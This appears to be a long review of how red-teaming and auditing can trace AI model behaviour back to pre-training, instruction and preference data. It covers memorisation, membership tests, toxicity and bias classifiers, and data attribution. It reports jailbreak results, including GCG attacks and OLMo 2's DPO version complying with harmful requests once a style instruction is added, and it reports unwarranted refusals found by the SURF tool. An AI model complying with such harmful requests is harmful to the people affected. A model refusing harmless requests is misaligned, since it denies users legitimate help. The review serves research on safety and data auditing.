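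A model's ability to describe a document is even weaker evidence that the document was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) discusses authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. A model could have learned enough to summarise the books from reviews and Wikipedia pages, without training on the books.

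Near-copies make it less clear what "in the training data" means. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was not in the data may overlap heavily with one that was, and that a lightly reworded text may keep its sensitive information without matching the original. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore treat near-copies as part of the training data. They argue that the completions Liu and colleagues saw after removing exact copies do not show that extraction is unreliable, because near-copies may have remained. This makes sense for privacy, since a medical note with a few words changed can still reveal the patient's illness.

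An investigator also needs to find out whether a "private" text was ever public. The personal details that Carlini and colleagues extracted came from public web pages, although people had shared them for another purpose. Some of the other memorised text had since disappeared from the web. An investigator who searches only today's web could therefore wrongly conclude that the developer had access to private files.

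### When extraction fails

Failing to extract a text is not good evidence that it was absent from the training data. Carlini and colleagues showed this with a list of links that appeared different numbers of times in one training document. In 10,000 samples, the largest version of GPT-2 produced every listed link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer.

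The choice of prompt also affects how much memorised text a model reproduces. GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of π after one prompt and 824 after a more descriptive one. Refusals can hide memorised text too. GPT-4.1 scored so low because it stopped continuing the *Harry Potter* book at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues found that starting from the openings of later chapters could reveal other memorised text.

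Some memorised text is too improbable to appear in any realistic test. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a tester with 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The training data also included the novel *Killer Instinct*, but the researchers found almost no sign that the model had memorised any of it, so neither extraction nor a more sensitive test would have revealed that the book was there.

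### Membership tests and the problem of dates

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, without needing the model to reproduce it. A typical test measures whether the model predicts the text better than would be expected if it had not been trained on it. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

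Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a powerful version of the attack that few outsiders could afford. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on different random halves of the same data, to learn how a model behaves when each text is or isn't in its training data. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained models with the usual single pass through the data. For one model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they used half as much data and went through it twice.

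Earlier papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 with tests that needed much less compute. Many of them had compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. Newer texts mention newer events, so one can often tell the two groups apart without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) told them apart this way and concluded that the published tests might not be detecting membership.

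Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer comparison around OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Where possible, they matched texts from inside and outside the data by date and quality as well as by vocabulary. They also searched the data to exclude outside texts that overlapped too much with it. Of 18 tests, the best had an average AUC of 0.68, and on pre-training data most scored between about 0.5 and 0.6. When the researchers deliberately used poorly matched texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

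Zhang and colleagues argue that even a much better test could not prove that a developer used a particular text. The accuser would need to know how often the test gives the same result for models trained without the text, and outsiders cannot train such models for a commercial system. Zhang and colleagues do consider extraction convincing if the output is long and unpredictable and the prompt did not reveal it.

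### Open data and planted markers

With an open model, investigators can search the training data to determine whether it contained a text or a close copy, even if the model never reproduces it. *Hubble* (2025) is a family of fully open models built to study memorisation, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. Its models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, which may memorise different amounts.

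Owners of text can prepare for a closed model by planting random marker strings, known as canaries, before anyone collects the text. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) measured memorisation by ranking a canary against all the other strings that its creators might have chosen. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news provider adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, it calculates how easily a model predicts the real number and compares this with the other possibilities. The chance of a false accusation is then:

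false positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

Here k is the lowest rank that the provider will accept as proof. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so if the real one must rank among the top 1,000 (k = 1,000), the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million.

Researchers often convert the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log2(number of possible strings) − log2(rank)

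A rank of 1,000 out of a billion gives an exposure of about 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Exposure is typically about 1 if the model has not memorised the canary. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which planted codes in fine-tuning data, notes that even a string that ranks first may never appear in the model's output. Canaries can therefore reveal memorisation that extraction would miss.

The calculation is valid only if the owner chose the canary at random and publishing it did not influence other training text. If someone copies an article along with its canary, the owner cannot tell from the test which copy the developer used. Canaries also don't help someone whose text has already leaked, unless that text happened to contain a random string.

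### Comparison with strings the model never saw

Some private documents do contain such a string. Suppose a clinic suspects that its appointment letters were in a model's training data. Each letter has a randomly generated eight-digit reference number. An investigator gives the model one letter up to the reference number, then records the probability the model assigns to the real number and to each of 999 other random numbers that the clinic never used.

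If the model had not trained on the letter, the real number would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 1,000. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 study gives the formula for turning the rank into a p-value:

p = (1 + comparison strings that score at least as high) ÷ (comparison strings + 1)

| Comparison numbers that score at least as high | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1% |
| 29 | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% |
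| 480 | 481 ÷ 1,000 = 48.1% |

The first result would be strong evidence that the model had memorised the letter's reference number. The last would be no evidence of memorisation, but it would not show that the letter was absent from the training data. The p-value is how often a letter that was not in the training data would produce a result at least this strong. It is not the probability that the letter was absent, which also depends on how likely a leak seemed beforehand.

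When an investigator tests many letters, some are likely to get low p-values by chance. If the investigator tests 200 letters and counts a p-value of 1% or less as a pass, about two should pass by chance. If 14 pass, the model has memorised an estimated 12 letters, or 6% of those tested. This would be good evidence of a leak, but the investigator wouldn't know for certain which of the 14 letters the model had memorised.

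Ordinary prose contains no random number, so investigators have to find comparison texts that are as similar as possible. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. That 0.04% is a couple of passages at most, and the researchers traced the one match they found to text that had been in the training data after all.

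This comparison also uses texts from different dates, so it may have some of the same bias as the early membership tests. If newer passages are harder to predict, the true share of false matches at 10 tokens could be more than a quarter. For books, the researchers used a later book by the same author as the comparison and removed quotations from older works.

Comparison texts can also reveal when a prompt supplies the answer. Cooper and colleagues examined a method that searches for a short prompt to elicit a chosen sentence. The method made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training. The Gretzky result therefore does not prove that the model had memorised the quotation.

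Most of these comparisons require the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. Commercial services often do not provide them, so outsiders usually have to rely on the text the model produces. They can run the same prompts on comparison documents, but output of a single phone number or short sentence will seldom show that private text was in the training data.

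## Do toxic or biased answers reveal toxic or biased pre-training data?

A model could learn to make a racist remark from almost any large collection of web pages, so the remark does not point to a particular text in the way that a long passage reproduced word for word usually does. Toxicity and bias are general tendencies that testers measure as rates over many answers, and very different collections of text can lead to the same rate.

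An investigator who wants to infer from a model's rate of toxic answers that its training data was toxic must know that toxic text reliably raises that rate and that little else does. Researchers have tested this by searching the training data of existing models and by training models on data they had changed.

### Toxic models and the web text behind them

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had early language models continue the first halves. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a widely used program that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

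| Model | Main training text | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | Mixed | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | Mixed | 44% | 82% |

A prompt counted toward these rates if even one of its 25 continuations was toxic, so the rates could be high even if toxic continuations were fairly rare. If every non-toxic prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, GPT-2 would reach 48% with only 2.6% of its continuations toxic. Prompts differ in how likely they are to do so, so the real share must be higher, but it could still be small.

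The choice of prompts also raised the rates. The researchers took equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half of the sentences were toxic. Judging by their counts, more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the first half of a toxic sentence.

Gehman and colleagues were surprised by the last row, which they describe as a model trained on just Wikipedia. But their description of the set-up states that both CTRL rows come from one model, which writes in different styles depending on a control token. The row is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do after training only on clean text.

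The researchers then searched GPT-2's training data and an open imitation of it, each with about 8 million documents. Perspective rated 4.3% of GPT-2's documents as toxic and 2.1% of the imitation's, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude offensive material. GPT-2's data included at least 40,000 documents shared in The_Donald, a community that Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

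Finding toxic documents in a toxic model's pre-training data makes a link plausible, but most web collections would contain some. An experiment by Gehman and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave GPT-2 further training on about 150,000 documents, either non-toxic or toxic. Its toxicity rate on non-toxic prompts was 48% before this training, 23% after training on the non-toxic documents, and 77% after training on the toxic ones.

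### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion weights, and varied the data. They started from two public collections, C4 (web pages) and the Pile (web pages, books, code and academic papers). For some models, they removed every document with a Perspective score above a chosen limit. They then tested the models with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the table, higher scores mean more toxic output.

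| Collection | Limit | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 |
| C4 | 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 |
| C4 | 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| The Pile | 0.9 | 97.4% | 80.4 | 41.9 |
| The Pile | 0.7 | 90.8% | 83.3 | 39.9 |
| The Pile | 0.5 | 80.7% | 83.3 | 35.0 |

Stricter filtering of C4 clearly made the models less toxic. But someone who had only the scores could not tell how the data had been filtered. Models trained on unfiltered C4 and on the lightly filtered Pile scored almost the same on non-toxic prompts. Models trained on two versions of the Pile scored identically on toxic prompts, although one filter had removed twice as much text as the other.

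Changes unrelated to toxicity filtering also affected how toxic the models were. A quality filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books made models more toxic. Removing all the books from the Pile lowered a combined toxicity score by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, raised it by 4.2%. The books contained the most toxic text of any source in the Pile, as well as some of the best written. An investigator might therefore blame internet forums for toxicity that came from novels or from too little encyclopedia text. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

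Developers can also rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced toxicity, made the writing slightly worse, and had almost no effect on other tasks.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

These results all concern models without safety alignment, but red teams mostly test finished chatbots. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the effect of toxic data changes with later training. They trained versions of a model with 1 billion weights on the same amount of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 social groups.

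| 4chan text | No detoxification | SFT | DPO | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.40 | 39.27 | 38.86 | 36.30 |
| 10% | 49.50 | 37.62 | 27.45 | 16.25 |

Before detoxification, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but afterwards it was less toxic, whichever method the researchers used. The difference was small for SFT and large for DPO and for steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Someone who tested only the two DPO models would probably have guessed wrong about which one had trained on 4chan.

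Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough toxic examples to represent toxicity separately from other ideas. They treat each idea, or feature, as a direction in the model's internal activity and define its entanglement as:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

Each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless feature, moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also changes the harmless feature by 0.8 units. With an entanglement of 0.1, the harmless feature changes by only 0.1 units, so developers can steer harder before they damage the model.

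In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. For the language models, the evidence is only indirect. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point better, on average, when the models had been trained on data containing 25% 4chan text than when they had been trained on data containing none.

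DPO worked best when 10 to 15% of the pre-training data came from 4chan, and the score rose again at 20%. The models were tiny by current standards, so the best amount of toxic text might be very different for larger ones.

The study's red-teaming result is weaker evidence. Under strong steering, the GCG attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on 10% 4chan text. The 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 17 percentage points. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, which could have lowered the quality of its harmful answers.

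O'Brien and colleagues cite this work and a second project as evidence that removing toxic text can leave a safety-tuned model less robust to some attacks. The second project, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. A keyword search of that data would find many harmful topics in text meant to make the model safer.

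The timing of data within pre-training also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models did better in ordinary use if safety data was introduced at the start of pre-training or a fifth of the way through. A list of the data's contents that left out their order would not show this difference.

Later training does not always reverse the effect of pre-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* changed how pre-training documents discuss the behaviour of AI, and the resulting differences in alignment lasted through post-training and through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The toxicity of the data, the base model and the finished chatbot can therefore rise or fall together or change in different directions, depending on the behaviour and the alignment method.

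### Political bias without hateful text

Training data does not have to be toxic to make a model biased. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pre-trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They used a classifier to remove hate speech from the six collections, which were similar in size. They then measured the models' views with the political compass test, which has a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

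The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the largest change, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most changes were small. RoBERTa's average change on that scale was 1.60 points for Reddit collections and 0.64 for news. Training RoBERTa for longer on more text did not make it extreme.

This is good evidence that data can cause a political leaning, but it doesn't show that we can reliably infer a model's data from its leaning. Feng and colleagues also tested existing models and found that BERT-family models were more socially conservative than GPT models. They suggest this is because BERT learned more from older books and GPT more from the web, but they also mention human feedback as a possible cause for the later GPT models. Even models of different sizes in the same family sometimes had noticeably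 different leanings.

When training data is open, researchers can compare it directly with a model's answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training documents and the models' stances, where 1 is the maximum. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 for a base model and 0.96 after SFT. The intervals were wide (0.59 to 0.98 for the base model), and a correlation does not show how strong a leaning is. If a model exaggerated every leaning in its data by the same factor, the correlation would still be 1.

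### Gender stereotypes in a corpus and in its models

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed comparison in *How Far Can Bias Go?* They studied Dolma, the pre-training data of the open model OLMo 7B. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words were more common than male words for only 28 of them.

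The researchers then collected more than 3 million responses about the same occupations from the base model and two tuned versions. For each occupation, they measured the distance from an even split. With two genders, their formula reduces to:

skew = |share of women − 0.5|

| Sector | Dolma | Base model | SFT version | Instruct version (SFT and DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
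| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Protective services | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average over all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the male skew in its pre-training data, Dolma. The Instruct version over-represented women in most occupations, but its average skew was 0.25, the same as Dolma's. The score doesn't distinguish the direction of the skew, so a share of 25% women and a share of 75% women both give 0.25.

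The later training data doesn't offer a simple explanation either. The instruction data used male terms 61% of the time, and even the preferred answers in the preference data leaned male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that DPO pushed the model away from the rejected answers, which leaned male more strongly. Inferring the gender lean of the training data from the Instruct model's answers would therefore give the wrong direction for every stage.

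Some of the apparent changes may come from differences in measurement. The base model completed unfinished sentences, while the tuned versions answered questions. The prompts were also about people at work, whereas the Dolma counts included any sentence that named an occupation. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examines how similar mismatches contribute to apparent amplification in image generators.

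An experiment that changes the data avoids this problem, because researchers give every model the same test. For *Pythia* (2023), researchers repeated part of pre-training with the gendered terms swapped. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones.

### What pre-training plants and tuning changes

To find out which training stage a bias comes from, researchers need to change one stage at a time. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) swapped instruction data between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Most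 of these are errors of reasoning, but the list also includes stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

For each bias, the researchers compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one that encouraged the bias, and scaled the difference to a score between −1 and 1. They treated each model's 32 scores as its profile. Models with the same pre-training had more similar profiles than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

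The base models showed little bias on the published examples. One test measured whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. OLMo's score went from 0.04 before instruction tuning to −0.32 after it, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. So a base model that passes a bias test may still be disposed to a bias that appears only after tuning. This limits what testers can learn by using the base model as a control.

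Itzhak and colleagues did not isolate pre-training data, however. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, and either could affect their profiles.

In red-teaming tests, fine-tuning often reduces bias. In *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with questions that invited prejudice about gender, race or religion, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Base models were often more susceptible than their fine-tuned versions. Without any attack, GPT-4 marked 29% of the base model Mistral-7B's responses about race as biased, compared with 4% for the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat.

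Much of that gap arises because Llama refused more often. Judging by a simple search for refusal phrases, Mistral answered 98% of the questions about race and Llama answered 42%. If every biased response was an answer rather than a refusal, about 30% of Mistral's answers were biased, compared with about 10% of Llama's. Refusals therefore don't explain the whole gap, and the two models also had different pre-training.

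A score of zero can also be misleading. GPT-4 gave no biased responses about race or religion in the plain test. Under an attack developed on several kinds of bias at once, 15% of its responses about race and 11% of those about religion were biased. Zhao and colleagues caution that a zero means only that the model showed little bias under the conditions tested.

Their results for the Pythia family also show how much scores can vary between models with the same pre-training data. Under an attack that discourages refusals, 56% of the responses about race were biased for the version with 1 billion weights, compared with 85% for the one with 6.9 billion. An investigator who compared only the scores could easily have mistaken the gap for evidence of different pre-training data.

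### When the toxicity classifier is wrong

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so researchers rely on classifiers to measure toxicity in training data and usually in model outputs too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that these classifiers make more mistakes on some people's language than on others'. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes reported in 2021 that a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Words for minority groups can also raise a toxicity score if they appear mostly in abusive examples in the classifier's own training data.

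In *How AI Fails* (2025), a classifier flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem.

The mix of test sentences can exaggerate these gaps. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that one language model wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When sentences differed only in the group they mentioned, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Of the 13 false alarms about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Differences between groups in how often classifiers missed real hate speech mostly remained.

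Small error rates matter a great deal when toxic text is rare. Suppose 2% of the documents in each of two collections are truly toxic, and a classifier catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents in the first collection and 4% in the second, which contains more African American English.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% | 2% × 98% = 2.0% | 3.6% |
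| Second collection | 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% | 4% × 98% = 3.9% | 5.5% |

The classifier rates the second collection as about 50% more toxic, though most of the documents it flags there are harmless. A model that learned the dialect from this collection would also get higher toxicity scores. The investigator would then find "toxic" data behind a "toxic" model, and the match would look like confirmation even though the same classifier error produced both results. Filtering the data with that classifier would lower the model's score partly by removing text written by Black authors.

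The errors may also differ between human and machine writing. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on 88% of a sample of human documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that other classifiers were instead about 20% more accurate on text from GPT-3 than on human text. Those classifiers' accuracy also ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the group targeted. Comparing a collection with a model's output therefore requires separate human checks of each.

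Even a classifier's pre-training can affect its judgments. When Feng and colleagues turned their partisan models into hate-speech detectors, the left-leaning ones did better on hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones tended to do better on hate against white people and men. The differences were mostly a few points or less.

### What testers can claim without the data

Testers who cannot see the training data can still report how often a particular judge rated a model's answers to particular questions as toxic or biased. They can also report whether tuning raised or lowered that rate if they have the base model, use the same prompt format for both models, and count refusals separately.

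If a model produces slurs unprompted, red-teamers can reasonably infer that its training data contained slurs, but this was almost certain before the test because nearly every large web collection contains some. It would be more useful to show that the data contained an unusual amount of toxic text, but to do that with a toxicity score, they would need to compare it with the scores of models of the same size and design whose training data is known.

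After alignment, a toxicity score may not identify a single share of toxic pre-training data, even when reference models are available for comparison. The DPO model pre-trained with 20% 4chan text had a toxicity score of 29.34. The score fell from 33.91 with 5% 4chan text to 27.45 with 10%, so a model with about 8 or 9% would probably have scored the same as the one with 20%. An investigator with a complete set of reference models would still have two very different estimates of the share of 4chan text.

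Removing a model's alignment first, as Bhardwaj and Poria did before repeating XEQUITEST, would not solve this, because the training used to remove it can change how toxic or biased the model is.

A biased answer is stronger evidence of biased pre-training data when the bias is unusual. Many text collections could lead a model to assume that engineers are men, but far fewer would lead it to tell a detailed false story about a small village, with invented names and dates. If a model repeats such a story without any hint in the prompt, investigators can treat it like other distinctive text and look for its source.

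## Can harmful behaviour be traced to instruction and preference data?

Researchers can test whether a harmful behaviour came from instruction or preference data because these datasets are far smaller than pre-training data. A team can score every example in a set of a few hundred thousand, edit the set, repeat that stage of training and see whether the behaviour has changed. With pre-training data, researchers can seldom do more than compare whole collections of text.

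### From a harmful answer to an edited dataset

A full diagnosis has five steps:

1. Find a harmful behaviour, for example by red teaming, and measure how often it occurs.
2. Score each training example by how much it seems to have contributed to the behaviour. This step is data attribution.
3. Remove the highest-scoring examples, or correct their labels.
4. Repeat the training stage on the edited data, starting from the same model as before.
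5. Run the original test again.

The scores in step 2 are estimates, and retraining tests whether they were right. Researchers also need the usual control, a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. They should measure utility and over-refusal again, in case the edited data made the model worse in other ways.

In principle, researchers could skip the estimates and retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out. A dataset of 378,000 examples would require 378,000 training runs. This method could also miss the cause if many examples have the same effect, since removing any one of them would barely change the model's behaviour.

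### Three ways to score training examples

Influence functions, which *More RLHF, More Trust?* applied to bias and other behaviours, compare gradients. Leaving out their correction for the way the weights interact, one small training step on a single example changes the loss on a harmful response by roughly:

change in loss ≈ −η × (gradient for the harmful response · gradient for the training example)

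Here η is the learning rate. If a model had only two weights and the gradients were (2, 1) and (3, −1), their dot product would be 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss would fall by 0.05, so the example would make the harmful response slightly more likely.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, list three problems with gradients in large models. Gradients take a lot of computing and storage, the effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of weights, and a change in a single weight has no clear meaning. LESS, a widely used gradient method, trains a small set of added weights and compresses the gradients to reduce computing and storage.

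A second family of methods compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For preference data, researchers can average the activations over each response and calculate:

b = activations for the harmful response − activations for the earlier, safe response

d = activations for the preferred answer − activations for the rejected answer

score = cos(b, d) = (b · d) ÷ (length of b × length of d)

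The vector b describes how the model's behaviour changed, and d describes what one preference pair rewards. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With b = (3, 4), a pair with d = (6, 8) scores 1 and a pair with d = (4, −3) scores 0.

The third approach is to have a language model read and rate every example. This needs no access to the trained model, but the ratings can only reflect what is visible in the text. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) cites earlier work that used gradients to find harmless-looking examples that break safety alignment. A language model checking for harmful content would probably miss such examples.

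To compare tracing methods, researchers often plant known harmful examples in a harmless dataset. Li, Zhao and their co-authors did this with three chatbots and counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring examples were planted. Their method, RepT, combines activations with gradients taken with respect to the activations instead of the weights.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
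| Influence functions | 5.6% | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| DataInf | 0.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 55.6% | 45.3% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100% |

DataInf, the approximation used in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did worst on all three models. That paper used it for a different question, about average scores over a whole dataset, but the result is another reason to treat the paper's attributions with caution.

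Pan and colleagues' *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* addresses another source of error, the neutral words that make up most of a harmful text and add noise to the activations or gradients that represent it. Reducing the effect of these words improved attribution substantially. The method outperformed the leading existing methods, most of which rely on moderation classifiers, at filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias.

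Finding planted examples is easier than explaining a behaviour that nobody planted. Planted examples usually resemble one another and differ from the rest of the data, so a method can find them by similarity alone. A harder test is to remove the examples a method ranks highest and retrain the model. In one setting of the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the 30 examples ranked highest by the attribution method LESS made the retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by a safety classifier.

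### How preference training weakened OLMo 2's refusals

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, investigated a harmful behaviour that arose by accident. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had released versions of OLMo 2 7B from just before DPO (the SFT version) and just after it (the DPO version). Both refused plain harmful requests. But when a harmless instruction about the answer's length or style was added, the SFT version still refused and the DPO version often complied. For one request to write disinformation, the DPO version complied in 95 of 100 attempts with the extra instruction and in none without it. The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

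The researchers had both versions, so they knew the behaviour had appeared during DPO. They then needed to find out which of the 378,000 preference pairs had caused it.

The researchers used the activation method. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the DPO version with the extra instruction gave a harmful response. They calculated b for each request and averaged the results. To check the average vector, they added it to the activations of the SFT version, which then complied with more harmful requests that included an extra instruction, but hardly any more of those without one. The vector had therefore captured this particular weakness rather than a general willingness to do harm.

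Many of the highest-scoring pairs asked for explicit or insulting material and gave detailed instructions about tone and format. The preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-scoring pairs contained similar requests with the labels reversed, so the dataset gave contradictory training signals.

The way Ai2 built the dataset may explain this. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored the answers against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one. An answer that followed every instruction could presumably outscore a refusal, even when the request was harmful. Xiao and Aranguri describe the pairs as apparently mislabelled, but whether some of them are depends on the developer's policy. For example, the prompt in one of the five highest-scoring pairs was only a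 request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

The researchers edited the data in three ways, reran DPO from the SFT model on each edited dataset, and tested the resulting models on 120 requests from real chatbot conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
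| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, slightly lower mathematics score |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics score |

This is strong evidence that the pairs helped cause the behaviour. Removing the 30,000 pairs, only 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number at random. Swapping their labels reduced it even more, as one would expect if the labels were the problem. But more than a third of the behaviour remained after the pairs were removed, so they were only part of the cause.

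The 84% result is harder to interpret. Each way of ranking the pairs picked out a different four source models, and the figure comes from the set that worked best. Dropping four models may also remove far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, any four would have supplied at least one answer in about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000. The result is therefore useful to a developer who wants to repair the dataset, but it does not show that those four models were the main cause of the harmful behaviour.

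When the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, LESS and a language-model judge both reduced the behaviour more than the activation method did. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the activation method reduced it most. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the vector and of retraining.

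Xiao and Aranguri started this work from a behaviour they had already noticed, but they also tried a version that doesn't require one. It compares many ordinary prompts with many preference pairs and groups those with similar vectors. From one group, they found that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, although they do not claim that this would have led them to the specific weakness.

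### Searching for failures and tracing them

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a tool that searches for failures, and TURF, which traces them to instruction data. Developers assemble this data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one thing. A chunk can also teach an accidental association, such as a link between formal language and computer code.

SURF starts from a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five randomly chosen attributes, for example a topic and a writing style. A judge scores the target model's responses from 0 to 100, and attributes that led to high scores are more likely to be chosen in the next round. Since SURF only needs to send prompts, it also works on closed models.

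For four of the six commercial models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all 75 prompts that SURF finally selected produced an unwarranted refusal. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 1%. SURF is designed to find the worst cases, so these are not ordinary refusal rates. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in the Claude models much rarer.

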